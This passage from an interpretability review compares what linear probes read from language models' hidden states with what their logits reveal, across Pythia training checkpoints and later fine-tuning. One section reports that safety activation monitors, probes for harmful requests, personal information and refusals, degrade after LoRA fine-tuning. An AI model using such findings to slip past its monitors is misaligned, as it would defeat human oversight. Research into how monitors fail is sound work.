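The study takes its standard of comparison from the information bottleneck, a theory of how to summarise a signal for a given purpose. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, use speech as an example. A transcript is far smaller than a recording but keeps all the information about the words. If X is the signal, Y is what we want to know, and T is the summary, the best summary minimises

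I(T;X) − β I(T;Y)

The first term penalizes keeping information about the signal, and β sets the weight given to relevant information. At β = 0, the best summary is a single point, which carries no information. As β grows, the best summary keeps more detail.

Suppose half the objects are metal, and material is unrelated to the answer or to anything else in the summary. Recording whether an object is metal adds ln 2 = 0.69 nats to the first term and nothing to the second, so an ideal summary leaves it out at any β. By this standard, a model has failed to compress its input fully if its logits reveal the material.

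The network's architecture makes such compression unlikely. Each layer adds its result to the existing vector through a residual connection, so a detail stays there unless some layer adds a vector that cancels it. Training does little to encourage this cancellation. If the model gives the right reply a probability of 0.99, the log loss is 0.01 nats however the other tokens divide the remaining 0.01, so a pattern among them that reveals the colour doesn't increase the loss.

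Training also has a much broader purpose than answering one yes/no question. The same network has to describe the sphere's material when someone asks, and it uses the same readout for every prompt. If Y is all the text that might follow, many details that are useless for this reply become relevant. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports that many open language models come close to the best possible compression for predicting the text that follows. That is compatible with leaky logits, because a good summary for general prediction keeps details that a single question doesn't need. The paper's estimates also rely on a few neighbouring tokens, so they don't show what happens to a particular detail of an input.

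Researchers disagree about whether neural networks generally compress in this way. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that small image classifiers first learn about the labels and then discard irrelevant information about the input. Later studies, summarised by Conklin and colleagues, found that the second phase can depend on the network's type of nonlinear function, and that networks can generalise without this second phase.

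### Longer replies and stronger probes

The test allowed only a one-word reply, so it can't show how much a longer answer would reveal. In *Language Model Inversion*, a decoder that saw only the text written by Llama 2 Chat never recovered a hidden prompt exactly, while one that saw a single full set of next-token probabilities recovered 23% of prompts exactly. The text-only decoder still got many of the prompt's words right. Nazir and colleagues used the probabilities from several steps of a reply and exactly recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier methods had, which suggests that a longer reply also reveals more to someone who can read the logits.

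Text can reveal details it never mentions. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), seven models wrote stories with a secret word in their prompts. No story contained the word, but for five of the models, guessing from the story which of two words was the secret worked 64% to 79% of the time. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) tried to recover a secret in a model's prompt from numbers the model produced. For Qwen3-8B, the method picked the right secret from seven candidates 68.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. It scored the numbers with the model's own probabilities, and it worked much less well with a different model's probabilities. Someone without the right decoder might therefore wrongly conclude that the text contains no information about the secret.

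The two versions of the image study show how much the choice of decoder can matter when it reads only two logits. For colour in Qwen3-VL, linear and neural probes agree to within about two percentage points, both on the two logits and on the best hidden state. But for noise strength, the linear probes had an error of 0.77 to 0.78 from the two logits, while the neural probe for Qwen3-VL had 0.24. A linear probe therefore misses most of the noise information in Qwen3-VL's two logits, and relying on one would lead to the mistaken conclusion that this information lies beyond the output.

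## How does the share change during training?

Most of the comparisons so far used networks that had finished training. During training, a network's hidden states and readout both change, so the share beyond the output can change because the states gain information about a property or because the output does. Researchers can track both the states and the output in open models whose developers publish checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights from different points in training. Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI trained each model for 143,000 steps and published its weights at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and at every multiple of 1,000.

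### Two sources of a change in a logit

A token's logit is h · w, the sum of the entries of the final state h weighted by the token's row w in the readout. Between two checkpoints, the logit changes by

Δlogit = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the change in the state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from the two changing together. Suppose the state moves from 2 to 3 along one direction, while the token's weight for that direction grows from 0.5 to 1.5. That direction's contribution to the logit rises from 1 to 4.5. Of this increase of 3.5, the state accounts for 0.5, the readout for 2, and their joint change for 1.

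*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the logits alone can't separate these terms. A model may start to answer correctly because its states have improved, or because its readout has learned to use information that was already there. The researchers therefore add a linear probe on the final state and a readout swap, which multiplies the final state from one checkpoint by the readout from another. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, Pythia-1B's state at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher logit than "are" with its own readout, but a lower one with the readout from the end of training.

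The readout changes most during a short period near the start of training. He et al. described each token's row at 32 checkpoints as a sum of a few shared directions, and measured how the strengths and angles of these directions changed. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, these changes coincided most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The result hardly depends on the settings, since 20 of 21 fits gave this window and the other gave the next one.

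The rows also come to reflect meaning at about this time. The researchers trained classifiers to tell from a token's row whether the word belongs to a category such as animals. In Pythia-160M, the classifiers' median accuracy over 35 categories rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.87, and for 33 of the categories the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000. In OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the readout changed most between 1% and 3% of the way through the main stage of pretraining, but this peak could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

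### A probe ahead of the model's choice

If the readout is still developing at step 512, the final state may already contain information that the model's choices don't reflect. He and colleagues tested this with 320 prompts like the one about the keys. They trained a probe to predict whether the subject was singular or plural, and tested it on prompts with nouns it had not seen in training. They took the model's choice to be whichever of "is" and "are" had the higher logit. They also tested other verbs, relative clauses ("The author that admires the senators") and reflexive pronouns such as "herself". The table gives accuracies, and chance is 0.50.

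| Test and model | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Choice, step 512 | Probe, step 2,000 | Choice, step 2,000 | Choice, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is" or "are", Pythia-6.9B | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Other verbs, Pythia-6.9B | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Relative clauses, Pythia-1B | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Reflexive pronouns, Pythia-6.9B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

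In the first test, the choice at step 512 carries no information about the subject, because a two-way choice that is right half the time is independent of the label when the two labels are equally common. By Fano's inequality, the probe's accuracy of 0.93 corresponds to at least 0.44 nats. The share beyond the choice is therefore close to 1 at step 512. It is zero by step 2,000. We can't tell how long the probe's lead lasted, because the choice had already improved by step 1,000, the next public checkpoint. With reflexive pronouns, the probe hardly led at all, since it and the choice improved together.

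The share can grow while the gap in accuracy shrinks, as the test with relative clauses shows. The gap falls from 78 points at step 512 to 45 at step 2,000 and 21 at the end. At step 512 the model's choice is wrong so often that reversing it would give the right answer 78% of the time, so the choice carries about 0.17 of the 0.69 nats in the state. At step 2,000 the choice is close to a coin toss and carries only 0.005 nats. By the end it carries 0.18. If the model errs equally often on singular and plural subjects, the share beyond the choice is about 76% at step 512, 99% at step 2,000 and 74% at the end.

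All these figures use the narrowest view of the output. A model that always preferred "is" would also score exactly 0.50, as Qwen3-0.6B did by always answering YES. Such a preference is plausible at step 512, because language models learn how common each word is before they learn to use the context. He and colleagues counted how often the margin between the two verbs had the right sign, which doesn't show how well the margin ranks the prompts. If the margin's AUC were already high at step 512, the model would be miscalibrated, and a fitted threshold would recover much of what the probe finds. If the output is taken to be the full list of logits, the share beyond it is zero in principle throughout training.

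### Does the readout lag behind the state?

None of the readouts from intermediate checkpoints did better than chance at extracting the subject's number from the step-512 state. If the readout were all that kept the model from choosing the right verb, a later readout should have been able to do this. So either the state must also change before the model can choose the right verb, or the readout must pass through a stage that the saved checkpoints missed.

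On ordinary text in several languages, later readouts help early states, but at step 256 they barely help on English. He et al. measured Pythia-1B's next-token loss on Wikipedia articles in nine languages. The step-1,000 readout lowered the loss by 1.50 nats for states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for states from step 512. Pythia trained mostly on English, but English accounts for only 2.3% of these predictions. On English alone, the step-1,000 readout raised the step-256 loss by 0.73 nats, and the best replacement readout lowered it by 0.05.

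The final readout also seemed to help with verbs. On step-1,000 states from Pythia-1B, it raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%. Eight of the 24,576 shared directions account for most of this ability. When the researchers removed those eight from a reconstruction of the final readout, accuracy fell from 90% to 49%. Accuracy was 94% when they kept only those eight.

But the gain from the final readout vanished when the researchers first rotated it to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible. Accuracy fell to 56.6%, well below the 80.0% of the state's own readout. A rotation preserves the length of every row and the angle between any two rows, so what the final readout had learned about how tokens relate to each other can't explain the gain by itself. The gain depends on which way the rows point relative to the old state. The next-token results are more robust, since the same readout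 remained the best after rotation for states from steps 256 and 512.

The most direct evidence comes from three 31-million-parameter models that He and colleagues trained from the same starting weights on the same text in the same order. Only the readout's learning rate differed, set to a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate, or four times the normal rate. A probe on the final state predicted which of four frequency classes the next token would fall into, and the researchers compared its prediction with the class of the model's top token. The probe's early lead over the model was larger when the readout learned more slowly. The model caught up by step 1,024 with the normal and fast readouts, and by step 2,048 with the slow one.

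In the slow run, the readout from step 512 also lowered the next-token loss of step-256 states by 0.91 nats, and this gain remained after the rotation. In the fast run, each state did best with its own readout. These results support the idea that a slow readout can keep information out of a model's choices. They don't fully isolate the readout's effect, because its learning rate also affects how the states develop. Each setting had only one run, and the readout makes up about 42% of these small models but only about 10% of Pythia-1B. From step 2,048 on, the model's choices beat the probe in every run, so the probe missed some of what the states contained.

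How fast the readout learned had little effect on the final loss. At step 128, the fast run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's, but the final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. A comparison of two training methods at an early checkpoint may therefore reflect how fast their readouts learn.

### What an untrained network already shows

A probe can succeed before the network has learned anything. He and colleagues asked Pythia-6.9B which of two numbers is greater. At the end of pretraining, the probe had an accuracy of 1.00 and the model's own choices had an accuracy of 0.63. But a probe on the same network at step 0 already had an accuracy of 0.86. A network with random weights still carries information about which numbers are in the prompt, and the probe can probably learn the size of each number from its own training examples. So the gap at the end of pretraining doesn't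 show that the network had worked out which number is greater.

The same problem appears in networks trained only on arithmetic. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained a transformer to compute one step of the Collatz sequence, which halves n if it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd. The model read and wrote numbers in base 8. It fitted its training examples early but did not give correct answers for new numbers until about training step 44,000. The table shows how accurately linear probes predicted two properties.

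| Source for the probe | Remainder of n after division by 16 | First digit of the result |
|---|---|---|
| The input digits themselves | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Untrained network | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Trained network, step 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Trained network, step 160,000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

At step 2,000, long before the model could answer new questions, the probe predicted the first digit with 93.9% accuracy. The probe reached 85.2% on an untrained network, so early training had added less than 9 points. Training did not improve the probe's accuracy on the remainder, which depends only on the last two digits of the input.

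A probe can also appear to find answers before the model can give them because the two are scored differently. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) reports such early success for probes on small transformers. One task is to say whether six binary digits contain an odd or even number of ones. At the last checkpoint before the smallest model reached its threshold for success, the model was right 49% of the time and the probe 87%. But the model had to write the whole word ODD or EVEN one letter at a time, while the probe got credit for each letter. Guessing the first letter and then completing the spelling gets six of every seven letters right, or 86%. The probe's score therefore doesn't show that the model's internal states contained the answer.

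Two-digit addition has a similar problem. The smallest model got 43% of the answers completely right, while the probe got 75% of the tokens right. If the probe's mistakes on different digits were unrelated, it would get all three digits of a sum right only 42% of the time.

### Recall through the rest of pretraining

Ravulapalli and Chadha studied which task a prompt had assigned to one of six names before some distracting text. This property takes much longer to learn than the number of a noun. *Legible Failures* (2026), an earlier study of the same problem, found that when models answered wrongly, probes were on average about 20 percentage points more accurate than a random choice among the tasks in the prompt (95% interval 10 to 30).

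The table shows results for Pythia-1.4B at checkpoints during pretraining, with 400 trials at each. The last two columns count errors in which the model gave the right task a probability of at least 1/6, the value for an even split among the six tasks.

| Step | Model's errors | Probe right | Probe right and probability at least 1/6 | Probe wrong and probability at least 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
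| 1,000 | 330 | 75 (23%) | 11 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 (23%) | 10 | 37 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 (51%) | 22 | 24 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 (83%) | 78 | 7 |

At step 1,000, the model's state and output both contained almost no information about the task. The model was right on 70 of 400 trials, about as often as random choice among the six tasks would be. When the model was wrong, the probe was right 23% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice among the other five tasks. The share at this step is therefore a ratio of two tiny numbers, and no experiment of this size can estimate it.

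By step 143,000 the probe was right on 83% of the model's errors. The output had also improved on the errors the probe got right. The right task had a probability of at least 1/6 in 15% of them at the start (11 of 75) and 35% at the end (78 of 225). In the other 147 late cases its probability was below 1/6, but a decoder might still identify it from the full pattern of logits. The counts don't show how any one prompt changed, because the saved files don't identify the prompts and the researchers chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint.

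A second experiment with separate analysis code avoided both problems. It used the same trials at every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B and fixed the layer once. The probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's own accuracy reached 61%. For every tenfold increase in training steps, the gap between them grew by about 18 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 28). We can apply the accuracy-based measure from the image test to the last checkpoint, with a one-in-six guess as chance:

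apparent share = (0.972 − 0.610) / (0.972 − 0.167) ≈ 45%

The probe's accuracy and the output's accuracy started to rise at about the same time, within the uncertainty of the test, so the growing gap between them doesn't show that the answer appears in the state before it appears in the output. However, the probe already beat its baseline at the first checkpoint, so the researchers could not see when it began to succeed.

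Model size also matters. Probes on a fixed middle layer stayed near chance in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but ended at 65% to 71% in those with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion. Probes on OLMo-2 models showed a similar rise, ending at 2.3 times the baseline in the model with 1 billion parameters and 1.6 times in the one with 13 billion.

### Two decoders on the same errors

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the logits contain the same information about the model's errors as the state. At two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, they compared a decoder on the final state with a matched decoder on the 25 candidate logits. The table gives their results on the test trials that the model got wrong. A positive difference would favour the state.

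| Step | Errors | Logit decoder's loss minus state decoder's | 95% interval | State decoder right | Logit decoder right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | −1.811 nats | −2.053 to −1.564 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| 143,000 | 193 | −0.007 nats | −0.179 to 0.162 | 14.0% | 18.1% |

Taken at face value, the early result would mean that the logits contain 1.8 nats more about the right task than the state does. That is impossible, because the network computes the logits from the state. If C holds the 25 relevant rows of the readout, the logits are CR, and a linear decoder A of the logits has an exact twin on the state:

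A(CR) = (AC)R

With unlimited data and no penalty on large weights, the state decoder could always match the logit decoder. The early difference must therefore come from the difficulty of fitting the state decoder, which had about 80 times as many weights. If the logit decoder did about as well as a uniform guess among the 25 tasks (3.22 nats), the state decoder's average loss was about 5.0 nats, equivalent to giving the right task a probability of 0.7%. The state decoder had fit chance patterns and assigned high probabilities to wrong answers.

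The late result is also hard to interpret, because the same fitting penalty could hide a real advantage for the state. Neither decoder did well on the errors, where picking one of the prompt's six tasks at random would be right 17% of the time. Two decoders that can hardly find the answer can easily have similar losses, even if one input contains more information. On all 250 test trials, the difference was 0.096 nats in the state's favour, with an interval from −0.051 to 0.238. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the late state contains more information than the candidate logits, but it can't rule out a modest amount more.

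The raw logits shifted toward the right task on these errors. The winning task's median lead over the right one fell from 2.9 to 1.6, so the winner went from about 19 times as probable as the right task to about 5 times. The right task ranked second in 5% of the early errors and 22% of the late ones. Much of the late figure may be due to chance, because a model that ranked the six tasks in the prompt above the other 19, but in random order, would put the right one second in 20% of its errors.

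### After pretraining

Developers usually train a pretrained model further to make it useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Preference training then teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested OLMo-2-7B before fine-tuning and after each stage. In 400 recall trials, the model made 194 errors before fine-tuning, 58 after it, 49 after preference training and 48 after reinforcement learning. The probe's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% with fine-tuning and then levelled off.

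If both sets of figures cover the same trials, the probe's lead over the model's choice shrank from 27 points to 10 during supervised fine-tuning. The probe improved, but the model's output improved more. The correlation between the probe's and the model's rankings of the possible tasks rose from 0.37 to 0.67.

Reinforcement learning on another task can make recall worse. The researchers also tested checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, which learned to write code over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Its recall accuracy with ten pairs in the prompt fell from 59% to 51%.

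Later training can also change how much written reasoning helps a model while probe accuracy stays about the same. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), probes predicted the carries in addition problems about equally well from the hidden states of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. But reasoning written by the final model led to more correct answers than reasoning written by versions from earlier training stages, whichever version read it. Dalton did not compare the probes with the logits, so we can't conclude much about the share from this result. The prompt's digits determine every carry, so probing an untrained network would give a useful baseline.

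### Probes that go out of date

To track the share through training, we must decide whether to keep one probe or train a new one at each checkpoint. During the reinforcement learning for code, a frozen probe from the base model fell from an accuracy of 0.864 to 0.714. A probe that Ravulapalli and Chadha refitted at every checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting thus recovered about half of the loss. The rest may be information that the states lost, or information that a linear probe can no longer find. (The study also describes a refitted probe on this branch that showed no clear trend, so even the smaller fall is uncertain.)

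Whether the probe is refitted or frozen can change the conclusion. If these accuracies come from the same ten-pair prompts as the model's recall, the refitted probe's lead over the model was 27 points at the start of training and 28 at the end, while the frozen probe's lead fell from 27 points to 20. The gap seems to shrink with the frozen probe, although much of the information remains in a different arrangement.

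*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports a broader test. Duan trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then changed the models in 12 ways and tested the probes again without retraining them. Some changes only quantized the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small addition to the weights.

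| Change to the model | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard quantization to 8 or 4 bits | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model | −0.057 | 54% |

The damage depended on what the probe detected. Across all the changes, 57% of the tests of personal-information probes showed a loss of at least 0.05, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Part of this difference may be because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information.

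Nearly all the information was still in the states. In 42 cases, new probes on the changed models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also fitted a map from the changed model's states back to the original model's, using unlabelled prompts. With this map, the old probes passed the repair test in all 111 cases that needed repair. The test was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUC or had an AUC above 0.70, but maps fitted to shuffled pairs of states failed. These results suggest that fine-tuning mostly moves such information around. We can't tell from them whether the share beyond the output changed, because the study has no output baseline.

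After a training update, the YES logit still corresponds to YES, but the entries of a hidden state have no fixed meaning. A comparison that freezes both the probe and the output baseline may therefore favour the baseline. The best threshold on the output can still shift, so a baseline that uses one needs refitting too.

On the logic questions of Villuri and colleagues, the offset in Qwen3-0.6B's margin rose from 2.6 standard deviations before instruction training to 4.6 after it, while the margin's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.887. The base version of the 4B model had no such offset. Its average margin was close to zero, and it answered 91.4% of the questions correctly.

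The two versions received prompts in different formats, so this comparison doesn't show that instruction training made the small model's offset worse. When the researchers gave the instruction-trained 0.6B model the base model's prompt, the AUC of its margin fell to 0.60. The instruction-trained 4B model kept an AUC of 0.981 with that prompt. The comparison also covers only the margin, so it can't show whether instruction training changed the share of the probe's signal beyond the margin.

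### Why one gap closes and another grows

The probe's lead over the model's output disappears early in training when the task is to tell whether a noun is singular or plural. When the task is recall, the lead grows through pretraining and then shrinks as the model learns to follow instructions. These results come from different tasks, layers and ways of measuring the output.

| Study | Property | State | Output view | Change in the gap |
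|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B | Number of the subject | Final state | Choice between two verbs | Large at step 512, gone by step 2,000 |
| He and colleagues, small models | How common the next token is | Final state | Class of the top token | Closes by step 1,024 or 2,048 |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha, Pythia-1.4B | Task of a name | One fixed layer | Top choice among 25 tasks | Grows throughout pretraining |
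| The same, matched decoders | Task of a name | Final state | 25 candidate logits | No advantage for the state found at either checkpoint |

The task probably explains much of the difference. Almost every English sentence gives a model practice in matching verbs to subjects, whereas recalling an arbitrary pair through distracting text is rarer and harder. Perhaps the output eventually catches up with the probe on both tasks, and pretraining ended before Pythia-1.4B had caught up on recall. The improvement in OLMo-2-7B after supervised fine-tuning fits this explanation, although it is a different and larger model. Relative clauses fit less well, since Pythia-6.9B still chose the right verb only 75% of the time at the end of training, when the probe was at 100%.

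The choice of layer also matters. In Pythia-1.4B, the best layer's lead over the last one grew during training, so some of the growing gap may come from information that is easier to decode in an earlier layer than in the final state. The choice of which output to compare with the probe matters most. Both the growing and the closing gaps compare the probe with the model's choice, so neither measures how the share beyond the logits changes.

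Few studies measure how the share changes during training. The comparison of matched decoders comes closest, but it covers two checkpoints of one model, and its result at the earlier checkpoint mainly reflects the difficulty of fitting the state decoder. A better test would fit decoders to the state and to several output views at every checkpoint, using the same prompts throughout, and compare the decoders' log losses. This test could already be run with Pythia's public weights.

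Missing records also limit what others can check. He and colleagues released their code, dictionaries and small models, but could not recover some settings of the probe used in their broader set of tests, including how many parts they divided the data into. Ravulapalli and Chadha report that their release lacks the program that produced their OLMo-2 pretraining results, so nobody can check how it chose its layers. The release also lacks the raw data for the later training stages. Ravulapalli and Chadha saved the states, logits and data splits from the matched-decoder test but have not yet published them, so other researchers can't refit the two decoders on the same trials.

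## What does the gap say about where a network holds information?

A probe directly tests only one of the three claims in the common description of its lead over a model's output as knowledge that the network has but doesn't use.

### Stored, present and used

A network's weights store a fact if the network can produce it when the prompt doesn't contain it. The weights can store the capital of France, for example, but not the task that a prompt assigns to a name, because that pairing is new in every prompt. Information is present in a run if its hidden states carry that information, whether it came from the weights or the prompt. The network uses the information if changing it inside the network would change the output.

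If a probe does better than the model's output, that is evidence that the information is present, but weaker evidence that the weights store it, because the probe may supply part of the answer. For example, a hidden state might identify only the country in a question, while the probe has learned the capitals from its own training examples. A failed probe doesn't show that the weights lack the fact either, since another prompt may bring it out.

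The probe's lead over the model's output also doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Karim and colleagues call information "used" when the model's chosen answer contains it, but this shows only a correlation. A model can reach the right answer through one part of the network while a probe reads the same answer from another. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the output changes.

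### Where a missing answer can be

When a reply is wrong, the right answer may still be readable somewhere between the prompt and the reply. It makes sense to start at the output and work backward, because if the answer is readable in the logits, we don't need hidden layers to explain it.

| Where the answer is | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|
| In the margin, behind a bad threshold | The margin ranks the questions well, and moving the threshold corrects the replies |
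| In the logits of other tokens | A decoder of many logits succeeds where a decoder of the margin or the candidate logits fails |
| In the final state, along a direction the readout ignores | A decoder of the final state succeeds where an equally well-fitted decoder of all the logits fails |
| In an earlier layer or at another position | A probe there succeeds where a probe on the final state fails |

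Each test depends on one decoder failing, but a decoder can also fail because it was fitted poorly or because later layers have put the answer into a form that a linear probe can't read.

Karim and colleagues report a case where comparing a probe with only the emitted word would give the wrong idea of where the network holds the information. They assigned a word to a key, repeated one filler token 256 times, and asked for the word. Qwen2.5-3B never gave the right word as its top token, yet among about 50 candidate words, the right one had the highest logit 78% of the time. With 128 filler tokens, the right word was the top token 6.5% of the time and the highest-ranked candidate 99.6% of the time. The answer was present in the candidate logits, but a token outside the candidate list had a higher logit.

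Karim and colleagues' main task assigns words to two keys and plants extra copies of the wrong word in the filler, so the model usually names a wrong candidate. The probe on the last layer was right on 74% of those errors. At the same position, probes were right only 1.9% of the time on the input vectors, no better than chance, and 8.3% in the middle of the network. The answer therefore becomes readable at that position only in the second half of the network, and it remains readable at the last layer. It is harder to tell where the answer is held in this task because Karim and colleagues didn't fit a decoder to the candidate logits. It could be in those logits, in other logits, or only in the final state.

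The answer also becomes harder for the probe to read as distance increases. With 512 filler tokens instead of 256, the model was never right, and the probe's accuracy on the model's errors fell from 74% to 39%. So some of the extra difficulty arises before the output.

To find out which components cause the errors, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with harmless filler and on one with misleading filler, copied one component's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much of the right word's lost margin this restored. Late attention steps restored the most, but no single component in the last eight layers restored more than 18% of the margin in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 23% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or 36% in Gemma-2-2b-it.

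The results for MLPs, the steps that transform each position separately, are harder to interpret. In Qwen, replacing the last MLP's output in the misled run with its output from the run with harmless filler lowered the margin by 3.3. The original output must therefore have contributed more to the right word's margin than the replacement did. This is hard to reconcile with the last MLP causing the error, though Karim and colleagues conclude that late MLPs corrupt the answer.

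With 1,024 filler tokens, repeating the right pair every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This shows that the model can use a nearby copy, but because the repetition adds information to the prompt, it doesn't show that the model already held the answer and failed to use it. The researchers' code can also repeat an irrelevant or wrong pair as a control, but they report results only for the right one.

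### Directions that the readout ignores

The idea that a system can hold information that doesn't affect its output has a well-known parallel in neuroscience. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017) describes an experiment by Kaufman and colleagues (2014) in which monkeys saw a target but had to wait for a signal before reaching for it. Neurons in the motor and premotor cortex changed their activity during the wait, yet the muscles didn't respond. Kaufman and colleagues proposed that this activity stays in the null space of the output, which consists of patterns whose effects on the muscles cancel. For instance, if a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, one rate can rise by 10 while the other falls by 10 without changing the muscle's response.

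The explanation is disputed. Lebedev argues that it seems to contradict earlier results, and the older view is that preparatory activity is a weaker version of the activity that causes movement. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* describes another possibility, a gate in the brainstem that blocks eye movements until the right moment. On any of these accounts, the brain uses the activity before it moves a muscle, so activity that doesn't affect the output can still be in use.

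*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* found neurons like this in GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. They write almost entirely along directions with very little direct effect on the logits, but they still change the model's confidence through the last rescaling step. Suppose a state has length 3, all of it along directions the readout responds to. If a neuron adds 4 at right angles, along a direction the readout ignores, the total length becomes 5. Rescaling divides the whole vector by its length, so the part the readout responds to shrinks from 3/3 to 3/5. A YES/NO margin of 5 becomes 3. YES is still the more likely answer, but its probability drops from 0.993 to 0.953.

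A probe that reads the ignored direction could therefore find information about confidence that the logits also contain. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) calls these neurons the closest documented example of a working subspace outside the readout's directions, but notes that they control confidence. They aren't evidence that the final state can contain the right answer to a question while the readout ignores it.

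A direction with a small effect on the logits can have a large effect on the prediction. In ten models, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* took the 5% of directions to which the readout responds least and replaced the final state's component along them with its average. This changed the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

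This is because these directions carry much of the difference between the leading candidates. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%. Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the split to 55% and 45%. The same change to two tokens with a probability of one in a million changes each probability by about one ten-millionth. A singular value weights both changes equally, so a small singular value doesn't prove that the readout ignores a direction. The directions it ignores can also change because, as He and colleagues point out, the network learns its readout during training.

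Later layers can read directions in a network's middle layers that the readout would ignore. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested whether later layers use these directions. They showed models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, so a model could normally predict the second half by copying the first. In four consecutive layers, they replaced each state's component along the weakest 5% of the readout's directions with the corresponding component from another sequence. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell almost to zero for most choices of the first of these four layers. Swapping components along other directions, chosen to do equal damage to general text prediction, left copying largely intact. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

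They then compared information in the prompt with information in the weights. Some questions came with a passage that contradicted a well-known fact, and others had no passage. This time the researchers shuffled the weak components among the positions of the same prompt.

| Qwen3-8B | No change | Weakest directions shuffled | Other directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the passage's answer (NQ-Swap) | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
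| Prefers the true answer, no passage (Cities) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Prefers the true answer, no passage (Sports) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Qwen's later layers seem to need these components to use the prompt, but hardly need them to recall facts. In Llama, preference for the passage's answer fell only from 0.83 to 0.65. The results support a warning in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) that measures based on the output will miss some of the computation in directions weakly aligned with the readout.

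Only the readout acts on the final state, so information along a direction that the readout truly ignores can't affect the next token. Later positions can still use the same information, but they get it from earlier layers.

### Earlier layers and sensitive directions

Ravulapalli and Chadha made two comparisons that seem to show where the network holds the information missing in their recall task. At seven checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, they compared a probe on the final state with a probe on the best layer. The best layer's lead grew throughout training and reached 31.7 percentage points. The final-state probe was then right about 38% of the time, 2.3 times the one-in-six baseline, so the best layer's probe was right about 70% of the time.

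This lead can't show that the readout loses information, because both states come before the readout. The task becomes harder to decode in the layers between them. If the readout lost information, decoding would work better from the final state than from the logits, but with matched decoders it worked no better on the late checkpoint's errors.

The other comparison used two subspaces at one middle layer. The gradient subspace contains the directions along which a small change in the state most affects the right answer's margin at the output. The class-mean subspace contains the directions that separate the average states for different tasks. The researchers projected the states onto each subspace and trained a probe on each projection.

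In the models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, the gradient-subspace probe fell further behind the class-mean probe as training went on. The rank correlations between its relative accuracy and the training step were −0.90 and −0.89. This could mean that these two models increasingly encode the task along directions that hardly affect the output. The decline did not appear in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where the correlation was +0.36. That result could easily be chance (p = 0.44), and seven checkpoints are too few to establish an opposite trend or rule out the original one.

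Even a consistent trend wouldn't show that the readout loses information. The gradient passes through every remaining layer, so its directions at a middle layer are not the readout's directions. It also describes the effect of very small changes toward an answer the researchers supply, and the network may use the information differently in a normal run. Their earlier study, *Legible Failures*, used a more direct test and found no sign that the output was less sensitive to the direction encoding the task when the model answered wrongly. If the network failed because it ignored that direction, we would expect lower sensitivity on those trials.

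### Steering a wrong answer toward the right one

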